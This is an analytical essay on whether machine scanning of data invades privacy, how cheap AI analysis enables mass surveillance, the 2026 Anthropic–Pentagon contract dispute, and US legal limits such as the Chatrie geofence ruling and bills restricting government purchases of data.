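In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch tries to accommodate both sides by distinguishing privacy from the right to privacy. A person's privacy depends on what others know about them, while the right to privacy protects people from certain inquiries. An inquiry begins when someone starts gathering evidence to answer a question. Someone who hides a camera in another person's home violates that person's right to privacy even if nobody watches the footage, but a neighbour who buys an X-ray device and leaves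 it in its box doesn't violate anyone's right to privacy.

This account handles the hidden camera better than a pure access account, on which the camera leaves the victim's privacy intact and the wrong must lie elsewhere. It also weakens Posner's argument, because an agency that collects everyone's messages to search for terrorists has begun an inquiry into everyone, whether or not an officer reads them. But Munch claims only that a violation of the right requires inquiry, so an inquiry into everyone does not necessarily wrong everyone.

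Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, thinks little depends on how we define privacy. He imagines a state that collects data on all its citizens but has perfect safeguards, so nobody looks at the data without authority and the state uses them only to enforce just laws. Königs sees no good reason to object to this, though he admits that even he would feel uneasy. He concludes that losing control over data is bad only because someone might look at them or misuse them. But he thinks that reading people's data harms them even if the reader never uses the information, although he concedes that this rests largely on intuition.

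Real states fall well short of Königs's example. He cites reports that NSA employees used surveillance tools to spy on their partners, and security breaches that exposed data on 50 million people in Turkey and 223 million in Brazil. Macnish adds that once a stranger has the diary, the stranger decides whether to publish it and could sell the contents, though publication would harm the owner.

A record can do harm even if no one reads it. In another version of Macnish's story, the diary belongs to a public figure, and the stranger pretends to have read it and demands £100,000. Macnish considers this worse than reading the diary and never telling anyone. So the first premise may be true, but people whose data an agency has collected and not yet read still have reason to worry.

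### What a machine can know

In *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, Elliott and Soifer (2022) defend the second premise by comparing AI to a neighbour's cat. They argue that privacy matters because people care how others see them and want to choose what to reveal to whom. Few people mind if a cat watches them, because the cat attaches no meaning to what it sees. In their view, an AI system is more like the cat than the neighbour.

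But unlike a cat, a language model can report what it finds. It can go through a year of someone's messages and write that the sender is probably pregnant. The sender's employer would understand that sentence, whether or not the model does. The ACLU similarly argues that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters because it determines the quality of the information flagged or retained. The computers Posner described searched for names and numbers, and mostly reduced the amount officers had to read. A system that writes a profile of everyone creates new information that anyone with access can read in a minute.

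Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger's Robot*, rejects the second premise. He starts from a theory on which people lose privacy when someone else gains knowledge of them. He argues that knowledge requires only a reliable way of forming true beliefs, which robots that find their way around a room already have without needing consciousness. Kerr claims only that machines can reduce privacy without any human involvement, and does not try to say when this is wrong.

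A critic could answer that a thermometer also registers a patient's fever reliably, and nobody says it knows the patient is ill. It is hard to say where measurement ends and belief begins. Kerr's other point, that machines can act on what they detect, does not depend on this distinction. If software refuses someone a mortgage because of their spending, the refusal has the same effect whether or not the software believes anything.

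Elliott and Soifer accept that automated decisions can cause such harm, but they classify it as damage to a person's security and reserve "privacy" for our interest in how other people see us. This usage is reasonable, though it means their defence of the second premise does not show that scanning is harmless.

In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2009) tries to refute the argument with a dilemma. If a machine understands the data it analyses, he argues, it breaches privacy. If it does not, a person has to complete the analysis, and that person breaches privacy. Either way, he concludes, data mining breaches privacy just as reading the data would.

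The second half of the dilemma is weak. A human completes the analysis only for the records the machine has selected, so Posner could agree and still maintain that everyone else is unaffected. A machine can also complete the process without human help or any understanding, as when a gate stays shut because a face does not match. Müller relied on experts who thought automated results were too unreliable to act on without human investigation. That is still a good reason not to arrest people automatically, but it does not stop organisations from automating smaller decisions.

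Software that scans data and acts on it can also be harmless. A spam filter scans every word of a person's incoming mail and hides some messages, and few people object. Müller himself says it would be silly to worry about a phone company's computer counting call minutes and printing the bill. The spam filter benefits the recipient, who can check the spam folder, and nobody else sees the results. If the email provider changed one rule so that messages mentioning a strike went to the recipient's employer, the software would be almost the same, but the recipient would have good reason to object.

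The change would also affect which errors designers tolerate. Müller notes that a spam filter should let junk through rather than block a message the user wants. In a search for rare and dangerous people, missing one is the worse error, so the search will flag many innocent people.

A hospital heart monitor, like a spam filter, serves the person it watches. A patient with a weak heart wants software to check every beat through the night, which no nurse could do. This is surveillance, and patients mostly welcome it. But it may no longer serve them if an insurer gets the readings.

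### People whom the system never flags

An agent has to examine every message to find the few that match a description, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones to leave out. In many systems, being examined has consequences even for people who are never flagged. A defender of scanning can argue that being examined makes no difference to people if it has no consequences, but that argument doesn't apply to these systems.

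A search can reveal something even about the people it does not report. Suppose an employer has an agent read the messages of 1,000 employees and report anyone who discusses forming a union. Fifty employees do, and the agent reports 45 of them and nobody else. If the employer already suspected that about 5% of employees were involved, the chance for any particular person was about 5% before the search. Only five of the 955 people the agent did not report are involved, so the chance for each of them is now about 0.5%. The employer has learned something about these 955 people without reading their messages.

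The conclusion of the harmlessness argument can therefore be false even if both premises are true. The employer is a person, and has learned something about people whose messages no human read. How much a watcher learns this way depends on the system. London police learn almost nothing about passers-by who trigger no alert, because hardly any of them would have been on the watchlist anyway and the cameras do not identify them.

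Scanning also affects people who change their behaviour to avoid an alert. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Taiwan worked with phone companies on a "digital fence" that notified the authorities when someone in mandatory quarantine left their quarantine site. Königs cites it to show how readily governments use surveillance to restrict basic liberties. There may have been good reasons for the fence in a pandemic, but its purpose was to keep people in, so it also affected those who stayed in and never triggered an alert.

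Königs worries more about what governments will use surveillance to enforce than about the loss of privacy. He quotes Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who revealed the agency's mass data collection in 2013. Snowden thinks a world in which machines enforced every law, down to the rules on keeping pets, would be "intolerable". Legislators may have set some penalties assuming that few offenders would get caught, and those penalties could be far too harsh if software caught everyone. Königs adds that democracies can decay, and that a worse government would inherit the system and the data.

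### Domination

Sparrow and Hatherley make a different objection, which applies even if no one loses privacy or changes their behaviour. They cite the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a free person does not live under another's arbitrary power. The usual example is a slave whose kind master never interferes, but who is still not free because the master could interfere at any time. Pettit calls this domination. Sparrow and Hatherley argue that surveillance likewise makes people vulnerable to the watcher, and that this matters morally even if the watcher never acts on the information.

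Applied to machine scanning, the argument is that an organisation that can search everyone's messages could probably find something to use against almost anyone. If only its goodwill prevents this, everyone whose messages it can search depends on that goodwill even before any search takes place, whether a person or a machine would do the searching. An agent that reads a company's messages may look only for leaked passwords today, but if managers can tell it to look for complaints about management tomorrow, the staff already have a reason to be careful.

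Taken literally, this seems to condemn every phone company. A phone company records whom its customers call and where their phones have been, and it could use those records to blackmail many people. Banks and doctors have similar power. Yet most people don't think they give up their freedom by opening a phone account.

The reply is that power dominates people only if nobody checks it. A phone company that misuses its records may face regulators, lawsuits and the loss of its customers, so those customers depend more on the law than on the company's goodwill. If an agency works in secret and answers to nobody outside it, the people it watches have to rely on its goodwill, even if its staff are as decent as the phone company's.

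This reply seems right, but it implies that machine scanning is not wrong in itself and that whether a given system wrongs people depends on the institutions around it. Those institutions usually exist but are imperfect. The promise that Singapore's ministers made about contact-tracing data was no check on the police, because the law already let them obtain the data. The court order on Medicaid data was only a partial check, because copies that immigration authorities should not have had still existed afterward.

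Posner thought publicity was an effective check. He saw only one valid reason to keep officials from reading the selected data, which was that they might use it to blackmail or intimidate political opponents. He considered this unlikely because American government had become "a sieve". Snowden's disclosures partly support him, since they exposed a very large secret. But a leak comes after the abuse has begun, and it depends on someone willing to take a serious personal risk. Posner also left out smaller abuses, such as an employee looking up a former partner, which need not involve a threat and may never attract a journalist's attention.

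Königs's perfect state does not refute the argument from domination, because its safeguards are perfect too. A follower of Pettit can agree that nobody there lives under unchecked power. A better test would be a ruler who will certainly never misuse the data, even though nobody could prevent it. If only the risk of access and misuse matters, this ruler's subjects have no grounds for complaint, but on Pettit's view they are still unfree. People's intuitions about this case probably differ, but nobody can be certain that a real ruler will never misuse the data, so in practice both views support much the same safeguards.

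### How people respond to human and AI watchers

If most people shared Posner's view, they should prefer a machine to a human observer. In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in China, Europe and the United States about traffic cameras and analysed 601 valid responses, about 200 from each region. Every participant saw a picture and a short description of three systems. In the first, human operators watch the video. In the second, AI analyses it and officers act on the results. The third adds public screens that show offenders' faces, names and identity numbers. Participants rated each system on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives average acceptance, adjusted for age and gender.

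| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI analysis | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI analysis and public display | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Europeans preferred human operators to AI by 0.93 standard deviations and Americans by 1.13. Researchers usually call a difference above 0.8 large. Both groups also considered the AI system riskier and somewhat less capable of making roads safer. Chinese participants accepted the two systems about equally. All three groups accepted the human operators to a similar degree, so the regions differed over AI rather than over cameras in general.

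The survey does not isolate the effect of replacing a person with a machine. In the descriptions, the human operators looked for accidents, while the AI also detected rule violations and picked out information about the vehicles and pedestrians involved, so participants may have disliked the closer scrutiny rather than the machine. Wang and colleagues also recruited participants partly through personal contacts and online platforms, so the averages may not represent the three populations. Finally, the answers are opinions about a short description, and people often say that surveillance worries them but behave as if it did not.

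Such surveys show that telling the public "only a computer" is watching may not reassure them, at least in Europe and the United States. But surveys can't settle whether machine scanning invades privacy, since most people could be mistaken about that.

### Chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid doing something lawful, such as attending a demonstration or looking up a disease, because they fear the consequences of being watched. Macnish compares this to the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. The inmates can't see whether a guard is in the central tower, so they behave as if one always were. Macnish expects people to behave similarly if the state holds their data and they can't tell whether it has looked at them.

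The chilling effect therefore depends on what people believe about the watcher, and they may be wrong. A government could deter protest with cameras that don't work. A secret programme has no chilling effect until people suspect that it exists. Telling people that software does the reading will reduce this effect only if they believe it and are not afraid of what the software might report.

EFF (2026), a US digital rights group, says that a growing body of research shows surveillance leads dissenters to stay silent, and that AI makes the problem worse. EFF wrote this in support of Anthropic, which was in court against the Pentagon after refusing to let the government use its technology to spy on Americans. EFF does not say how large the effect is or separate the effect of AI from that of surveillance in general. In the Medicaid case, health care providers described immigrants avoiding care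 but did not measure the effect.

There is firmer evidence that watching changes behaviour, though in this case the change was beneficial and the watcher was human. In Srigley and colleagues' study, hospital staff cleaned their hands far more often when an auditor was in sight. The sensors in the dispensers were always counting, so the machine alone did not keep staff at the higher rate. Staff may have had little to fear from the sensors. A count of how often a dispenser releases soap gets nobody into trouble, whereas an agent that reports named employees to their manager could.

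## How lower costs lead from targeted to mass surveillance

Targeted surveillance starts with a particular person, such as a suspect detectives decide to follow. Mass surveillance covers a whole population, and the watcher decides only later whom to look at more closely. Some systems fit both descriptions. London's live facial recognition scans everyone who walks past, but it issues alerts only for people the police have already put on a list.

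A common argument holds that AI makes mass surveillance practical by making it cheap:

1. In the past, the cost of watching people protected most of them more than the law did.
2. AI removes most of that cost.
3. Nothing else has replaced the protection.
4. Therefore, governments and companies can now watch whole populations.

### The cost of following someone

During the Vietnam War, the US Army monitored civil rights groups and anti-war demonstrators. According to Just Security, the Army used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. That was only about one American in 2,000. At the same rate, keeping files on everyone would have taken some three million agents.

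In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a case in which police had used a GPS device to track a suspect's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, so police rarely did it.

Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what federal agents would spend to track one person around the clock. They assumed that an agent's time cost $50 an hour and left out equipment purchases. The table gives their figures for 28 days of tracking.

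| Method | Cost per hour | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Two agents in a car, following a radio beacon | $105 | $70,760 |
| Phone location from the most expensive network | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest network | $0.04 | $30 |

Most of the saving comes from needing fewer people. Two agents still have to follow a radio beacon by car, but they spend time on a GPS device only when they install and remove it.

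With $10 million, an agency could follow 54 people for four weeks by car, about 42,000 by GPS or 333,000 through the cheapest phone network. It would have to choose carefully whom to follow by car, but by phone it could track a whole city and decide later whom to look at more closely.

Bankston and Soltani proposed a legal test based on such figures. They argued that if a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, it violates the reasonable expectation of privacy that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects. The test would call for new legal limits on GPS tracking but not on the radio beacon, because using a beacon is less than three times cheaper than using five cars. Critics may object that the test punishes the police for being efficient. The two reply that they welcome efficiency but not a sudden, unchecked increase in police power.

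They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A more serious problem is that the result depends on which older method a court uses for comparison. If costs halve every year, for example, a new method is never ten times cheaper than the previous year's, but it is sixteen times cheaper than the one from four years earlier.

### The cost of examining the results

The tracking figures also leave out the cost of analyzing the data. If an analyst spent an hour on each of those 333,000 phone records, the job would take 128 people a full year and cost almost $17 million, more than collecting the data. AI reduces this cost. Thees and colleagues' agents cost $2.24 per attempt, so running them once on every record would cost about $750,000, although they would only try to name someone from a location record, which is just one of the things an analyst might do.

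James Ball, a journalist who reported on Edward Snowden's disclosures, argues in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the NSA used to collect far more than it could analyse. After spending billions of dollars, the agency could show Congress only that its mass collection had helped detect one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. That result fits Ball's explanation but doesn't prove it, since there may have been few plots to find.

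The cost of watching a camera is easier to estimate. Suppose software sends a vision-language model one frame every ten seconds, or 8,640 frames a day. Suppliers charge by the token, the unit in which models process text and images. If each frame takes 1,000 tokens, a camera uses about 3,154 million tokens a year, so

yearly cost = 3,154 × price per million tokens

At $0.10 per million tokens, the analysis costs about $315 a year.

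Watching one screen day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, which is between three and four people working the 2,600 hours a year that Bankston and Soltani assume for federal agents. A security guard would cost less than an agent and could watch several screens at once, though less attentively. The table assumes a guard who costs $20 an hour and watches ten screens.

| Who or what watches | Yearly cost per camera |
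|---|---|
| Federal agents, one screen each | $438,000 |
| Guards, ten screens each | $17,520 |
| Model at $5 per million tokens | $15,768 |
| Model at $1 per million tokens | $3,154 |
| Model at $0.10 per million tokens | $315 |

The saving therefore depends on the model. An expensive model costs almost as much as a guard watching ten screens, while the cheapest in the table costs less than a fiftieth as much. Stanley's estimate of ten cents per hour of video in early 2025 comes to $876 a year for video running around the clock, or about $0.28 per million tokens in this example.

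At one frame every ten seconds, someone walking at a normal pace covers about 14 metres between frames and could cross a narrow view unseen. Sending a frame every second would cut that distance to about 1.4 metres but cost ten times as much. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the camera, storage and the model's text output.

### Costs that remain

Cheap analysis still produces errors that people have to sort out. If the model wrongly flags one frame in 1,000, each camera produces almost nine false alerts a day. Paying a guard to spend five minutes on each alert would cost about $5,300 a year per camera, 17 times as much as the analysis at the lowest price.

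Acting on an alert can cost even more. The Met needs officers nearby whenever it uses its cameras, which limits how often it can do so. But an official can add a name to a watchlist or refuse a visa application in a minute, and the agency may face no consequences for mistakes if the people affected never find out about them.

An agency can also examine everyone, even if it can act against only a few. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), another US civil liberties group, describe an example in a court brief filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Citing the Associated Press, they say that US Customs and Border Protection analyses drivers' travel patterns on a large scale and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search.

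Surveillance also requires access to data, which agencies in the United States can often buy. The ACLU and CDT cite a memorandum in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged buying location data from US smartphones for two and a half years. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Several military agencies have also bought internet traffic records that can reveal which websites people visit. Just Security describes one such database as growing by more than 100 billion records a day.

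A rare trait is hard to predict from weak data, however large the budget, so Ball goes too far in writing that pervasive surveillance is now a matter of policy and budget alone. But that difficulty offers little protection from a government that doesn't mind accusing innocent people.

The premise that nothing has replaced the old protection is also too strong. The Supreme Court has ruled that the government needs a warrant for some location records, and companies can refuse to sell their technology for certain uses. Neither protection reliably covers data that an agency buys, and bills to restrict such purchases have not become law. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion. US agencies can now afford to examine data on very large populations, but the results will contain many errors, and the agencies can follow up on only some of the results.

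### Differences of degree

A sceptic might say that AI-enabled mass surveillance is only more of what police and spies have always done. Lee and colleagues' review of 321 AI privacy incidents seems to support this view, since it found that AI had worsened surveillance risks but created no new ones.

The definitions used in the review weaken this objection. Lee and colleagues count a risk as *created* by AI only if AI is what fundamentally makes it possible. If the risk already existed and AI increased its scale, scope, frequency or intensity, they count it as *exacerbated*. Going from following 54 people to following everyone in a city would count as exacerbating an old risk, so their finding doesn't show that the change is small.

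A large enough change of degree can also alter who is watched. When surveillance is expensive, most people can assume that nobody is following them unless they have attracted suspicion. Cheap surveillance lets an agency keep records on everyone, including people who have never given anyone a reason to follow them. If the agency later becomes interested in someone, it can look up where that person went last year. The ACLU and CDT similarly reply that AI surveillance is "orders of magnitude" more comprehensive and intrusive than what came before.

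Even Richard Posner, who wrote in 2005 that machine processing cannot in itself invade privacy, took the cost argument seriously. In a 2007 ruling on GPS tracking that Bankston and Soltani quote, he wrote that new technologies allow "wholesale surveillance", which used to be too expensive. He left open whether such a programme could raise a constitutional question.

The reply does not show where targeted surveillance ends and mass surveillance begins. In 2026, that question became part of a dispute over a military contract.

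### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Its contract with Anthropic ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, the Pentagon asked to use the models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to give up the two exceptions.

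In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life.

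Anthropic wanted its contract to explicitly bar the Pentagon from collecting Americans' public information in bulk, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*. The ban would have covered location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers, but the Pentagon refused it.

The Pentagon said such a clause was unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer argues that the military cannot plan reliably if the supplier of an essential system controls its lawful uses.

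That is a reasonable concern, and it would apply even if Anthropic were right about surveillance. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios, in *AI's mass surveillance problem*, that neither the Pentagon nor a company should be writing these rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the quarrel had more to do with personalities and politics than with policy. Personal hostility certainly played a part, but the two sides also really disagreed over the clause on bulk data, because the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting it if it did not intend to do what the clause prohibited. The Pentagon would reply that accepting one supplier's veto invites others.

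On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

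#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main terms, which allow the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios pointed out that this wording did not mention public information, the issue over which Anthropic's talks had failed.

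On 2 March, OpenAI announced an additional clause that prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. On paper, this gave OpenAI much of what the Pentagon had refused Anthropic a few days earlier.

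The scope of the clause depends on the meaning of "deliberate". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* asks how the word applies to Americans whose data an agency collects incidentally. For example, an analyst might have a model search the movements of ten million phones in the United States for a few foreign agents. The model would examine the records of millions of Americans, but the Pentagon could say it was deliberately tracking only the foreign agents.

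The law could also change. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) notes that the contract relies partly on Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The published extract supports this only in part, because it gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but refers to the intelligence directives only as "applicable".

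Besides relying on the wording, OpenAI runs the models on cloud servers, uses classifiers to check for prohibited uses and involves staff with security clearances. These measures could catch an obvious violation, but whoever designs the classifier has to decide whether a search of purchased data counts as a violation.

#### The lawsuits

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. She set aside one designation on 27 August.

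In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, the judges traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. They weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

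On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a prediction. Unless the full court intervenes, the designation upheld in September remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in San Francisco.

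The lawsuits concern what the Pentagon may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, so they may never resolve whether analysing purchased data is surveillance. The two sides disagreed about that question, although both said they opposed mass domestic surveillance of Americans.

### Whether analysing purchased data is surveillance

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In *Chatrie*, it extended this reasoning to shorter periods. According to Just Security, agencies maintain that these rulings apply only when the government compels a company to produce records.

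Buying phone data compels nobody, since the broker is willing to sell it and the phone's owner agreed, at least formally, to let an app collect it. It seems odd to forbid the US military to buy a file that an advertiser or a foreign company can buy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the military may use publicly available information only for authorised national security missions and under strict oversight. A broad definition of surveillance could also cover harmless work, such as an army engineer using phone data to count the cars on an evacuation route, because this involves analysing the movements of a whole population.

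The opposing argument is that buying data is still surveillance, because a year of someone's movements reveals the same clinic visits and religious services whether an agency demanded the data or bought it. A detective who pays a doorman for notes on a tenant is still watching the tenant, even if the doorman sells them willingly. Sparrow and Hatherley's definition of surveillance also makes no exception for purchased data.

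Consent is also weaker than the government's argument suggests, because people who share their location with a weather app rarely expect the military to receive it. The government, unlike an advertiser, can also use the data to arrest people. According to a 2022 report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, quoted by the ACLU and CDT, the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had that effect. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that commercially available information would be top secret if the agency had collected it by traditional methods.

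The case for calling this surveillance is stronger, provided that the term applies to analysing the data rather than buying it. An analyst who searches a purchased file for phones that were at a protest, then uses a model to identify their owners, is conducting surveillance in the ordinary sense. If the search covers everyone's records and none of those people was a suspect beforehand, it is mass surveillance. An agency that buys the same file and never opens it has collected data without scrutinising anyone, and the engineer who counts cars isn't scrutinising anyone in particular.

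This does not make the search illegal. Whether an agency needs a warrant may still depend on whether it buys the data or demands it, and the government's argument is strongest on this point. But this means that mass domestic surveillance is not necessarily unlawful. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's AI negotiations, said that the Pentagon "does not engage in any unlawful domestic surveillance". That could be true even if the Pentagon analysed purchased records of every American.

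## Legal and technical limits on collection, analysis and alerts

Most limits on surveillance restrict only one stage, whether that is collecting data, analysing it or acting on an alert. For example, a rule that makes police get a warrant before demanding phone records does not cover records they already hold or can buy.

### Warrants for phone location records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and the judge who issues it must find a fair probability that the search will uncover such evidence. For decades, this protection did not cover most records held by companies. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court ruled that people who give information to a bank or phone company take the risk that it will reach the police, a rule called the third-party doctrine.

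The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had made a phone company hand over records of the antennas a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they reveal so much and people can hardly avoid creating them. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

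In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police had only a place and a time, whereas in *Carpenter* they already had a suspect. A man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and cameras showed him approaching it, apparently talking on a phone. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which makes a company search its records for phones that were near a crime. The warrant was addressed to Google, whose Location History service logged the movements of users who had turned it on.

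| Step | What Google supplied | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Positions anywhere during two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names and contact details | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. Leaving out names in the first two steps only partly protected people. The second set of records showed some users going to homes, a school and a hospital, and a home address can be enough to find a name. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that police had first asked for the wider data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

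On 29 June 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that obtaining Chatrie's location history was a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compared the data with the records in *Carpenter*.

| | Records in *Carpenter* | Location History |
|---|---|---|
| Points per day | 101 on average | About 720 |
| Precision | An area of 0.3 to 10 square kilometres | About 20 metres |
| Can show the floor of a building | No | Yes |

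The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count. At one point every two minutes, two hours still gives about 60 points. Kagan replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She also noted that police choose the two hours afterwards, from a database that covers everything. They can pick the hours that matter, so a time limit restrains them less than it seems to. A fixed limit would also be easy to get around. If requests for up to six hours were exempt, an officer might ask for one morning and then, separately, for the afternoon.

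The government also argued that users had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly prompted them to do so, warning Android users that their devices might not "work correctly" without it. She added that the prompt did not include how often Google would record their location. She refused to treat each agreement on a smartphone as giving up constitutional protection, because almost everything people do on one involves agreeing to something.

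In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito considered two hours of location data from around a public place far less revealing than the records in *Carpenter*, and noted that most Google account holders do not use Location History. He also asked why phone locations should have more protection than bank records, which police can still obtain without a warrant. Card payments can also reveal a visit to a clinic or a donation to a political group. The majority's distinction is hard to defend for someone who pays for everything by card, but this could equally be a reason to protect bank records.

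#### Questions that remain open

The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid by examining each step, including how much freedom the police had to choose whose data to request next. Chatrie will probably gain nothing even if the warrant was invalid, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith.

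Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History, because in July 2025 it began storing that data on users' own devices. But many other apps still collect locations. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them.

It is also unclear how the ruling applies to other searches that start without a suspect. These include demands for the names of everyone who typed a certain phrase into a search engine, and tower dumps, which list every phone that connected to an antenna during a given period. In August 2026, Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine* page reported that a federal judge in Mississippi had upheld the rejection of FBI warrants for tower dumps because the warrants were not specific enough.

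Requiring a warrant does not necessarily make searches rare. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Police were already getting warrants in those years, so how far *Chatrie* restrains them will depend on how strictly judges review the warrants.

### Buying data instead of demanding it

Agencies treat purchased records as outside *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* because the seller hands them over willingly. The *Chatrie* majority wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the information, which fits the agencies' view. But the majority also described the search as the moment when the government "accesses" location records, and an agency accesses them whether or not it pays. The majority added that using a phone in ordinary ways does not mean sharing information that companies can then freely pass to the government.

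Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason, which could make purchases of location data harder to challenge. He regarded the location history as Chatrie's property, partly because Google's terms called it the user's information and promised to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Someone whose weather app reserves the right to sell location data would have a weaker property claim.

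In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026), a senator said FBI Director Kash Patel had confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' location data. The intelligence agencies adopted a framework for commercial data in 2024 that calls for extra protection of "sensitive" information, but it does not list location tracking as sensitive, according to Just Security. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information and which safeguards to apply.

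#### Bills in Congress

In 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up. According to a letter from the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, the House had also added such a restriction to the annual defence bill in 2023, without opposition.

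Two newer bills, the SAFE Act and the Government Surveillance Reform Act, address the same gap, according to POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*. Title II of the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* would bar federal law enforcement from buying personal data from data brokers. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

Their prospects depend partly on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from US companies, including some exchanged with Americans. In a summary, Rep. Lofgren's office presents the law's approaching expiry as a chance to reform surveillance more broadly. The Reform Act would renew Section 702 for four years in exchange for new restrictions.

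Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection could continue because a court had approved a year of it in March. The lapse therefore put less pressure on Congress. In November, some lawmakers wanted to renew the law through the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, argues that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform Section 702. If Congress renews it without a rule on purchases, supporters of such a rule will lose much of their leverage.

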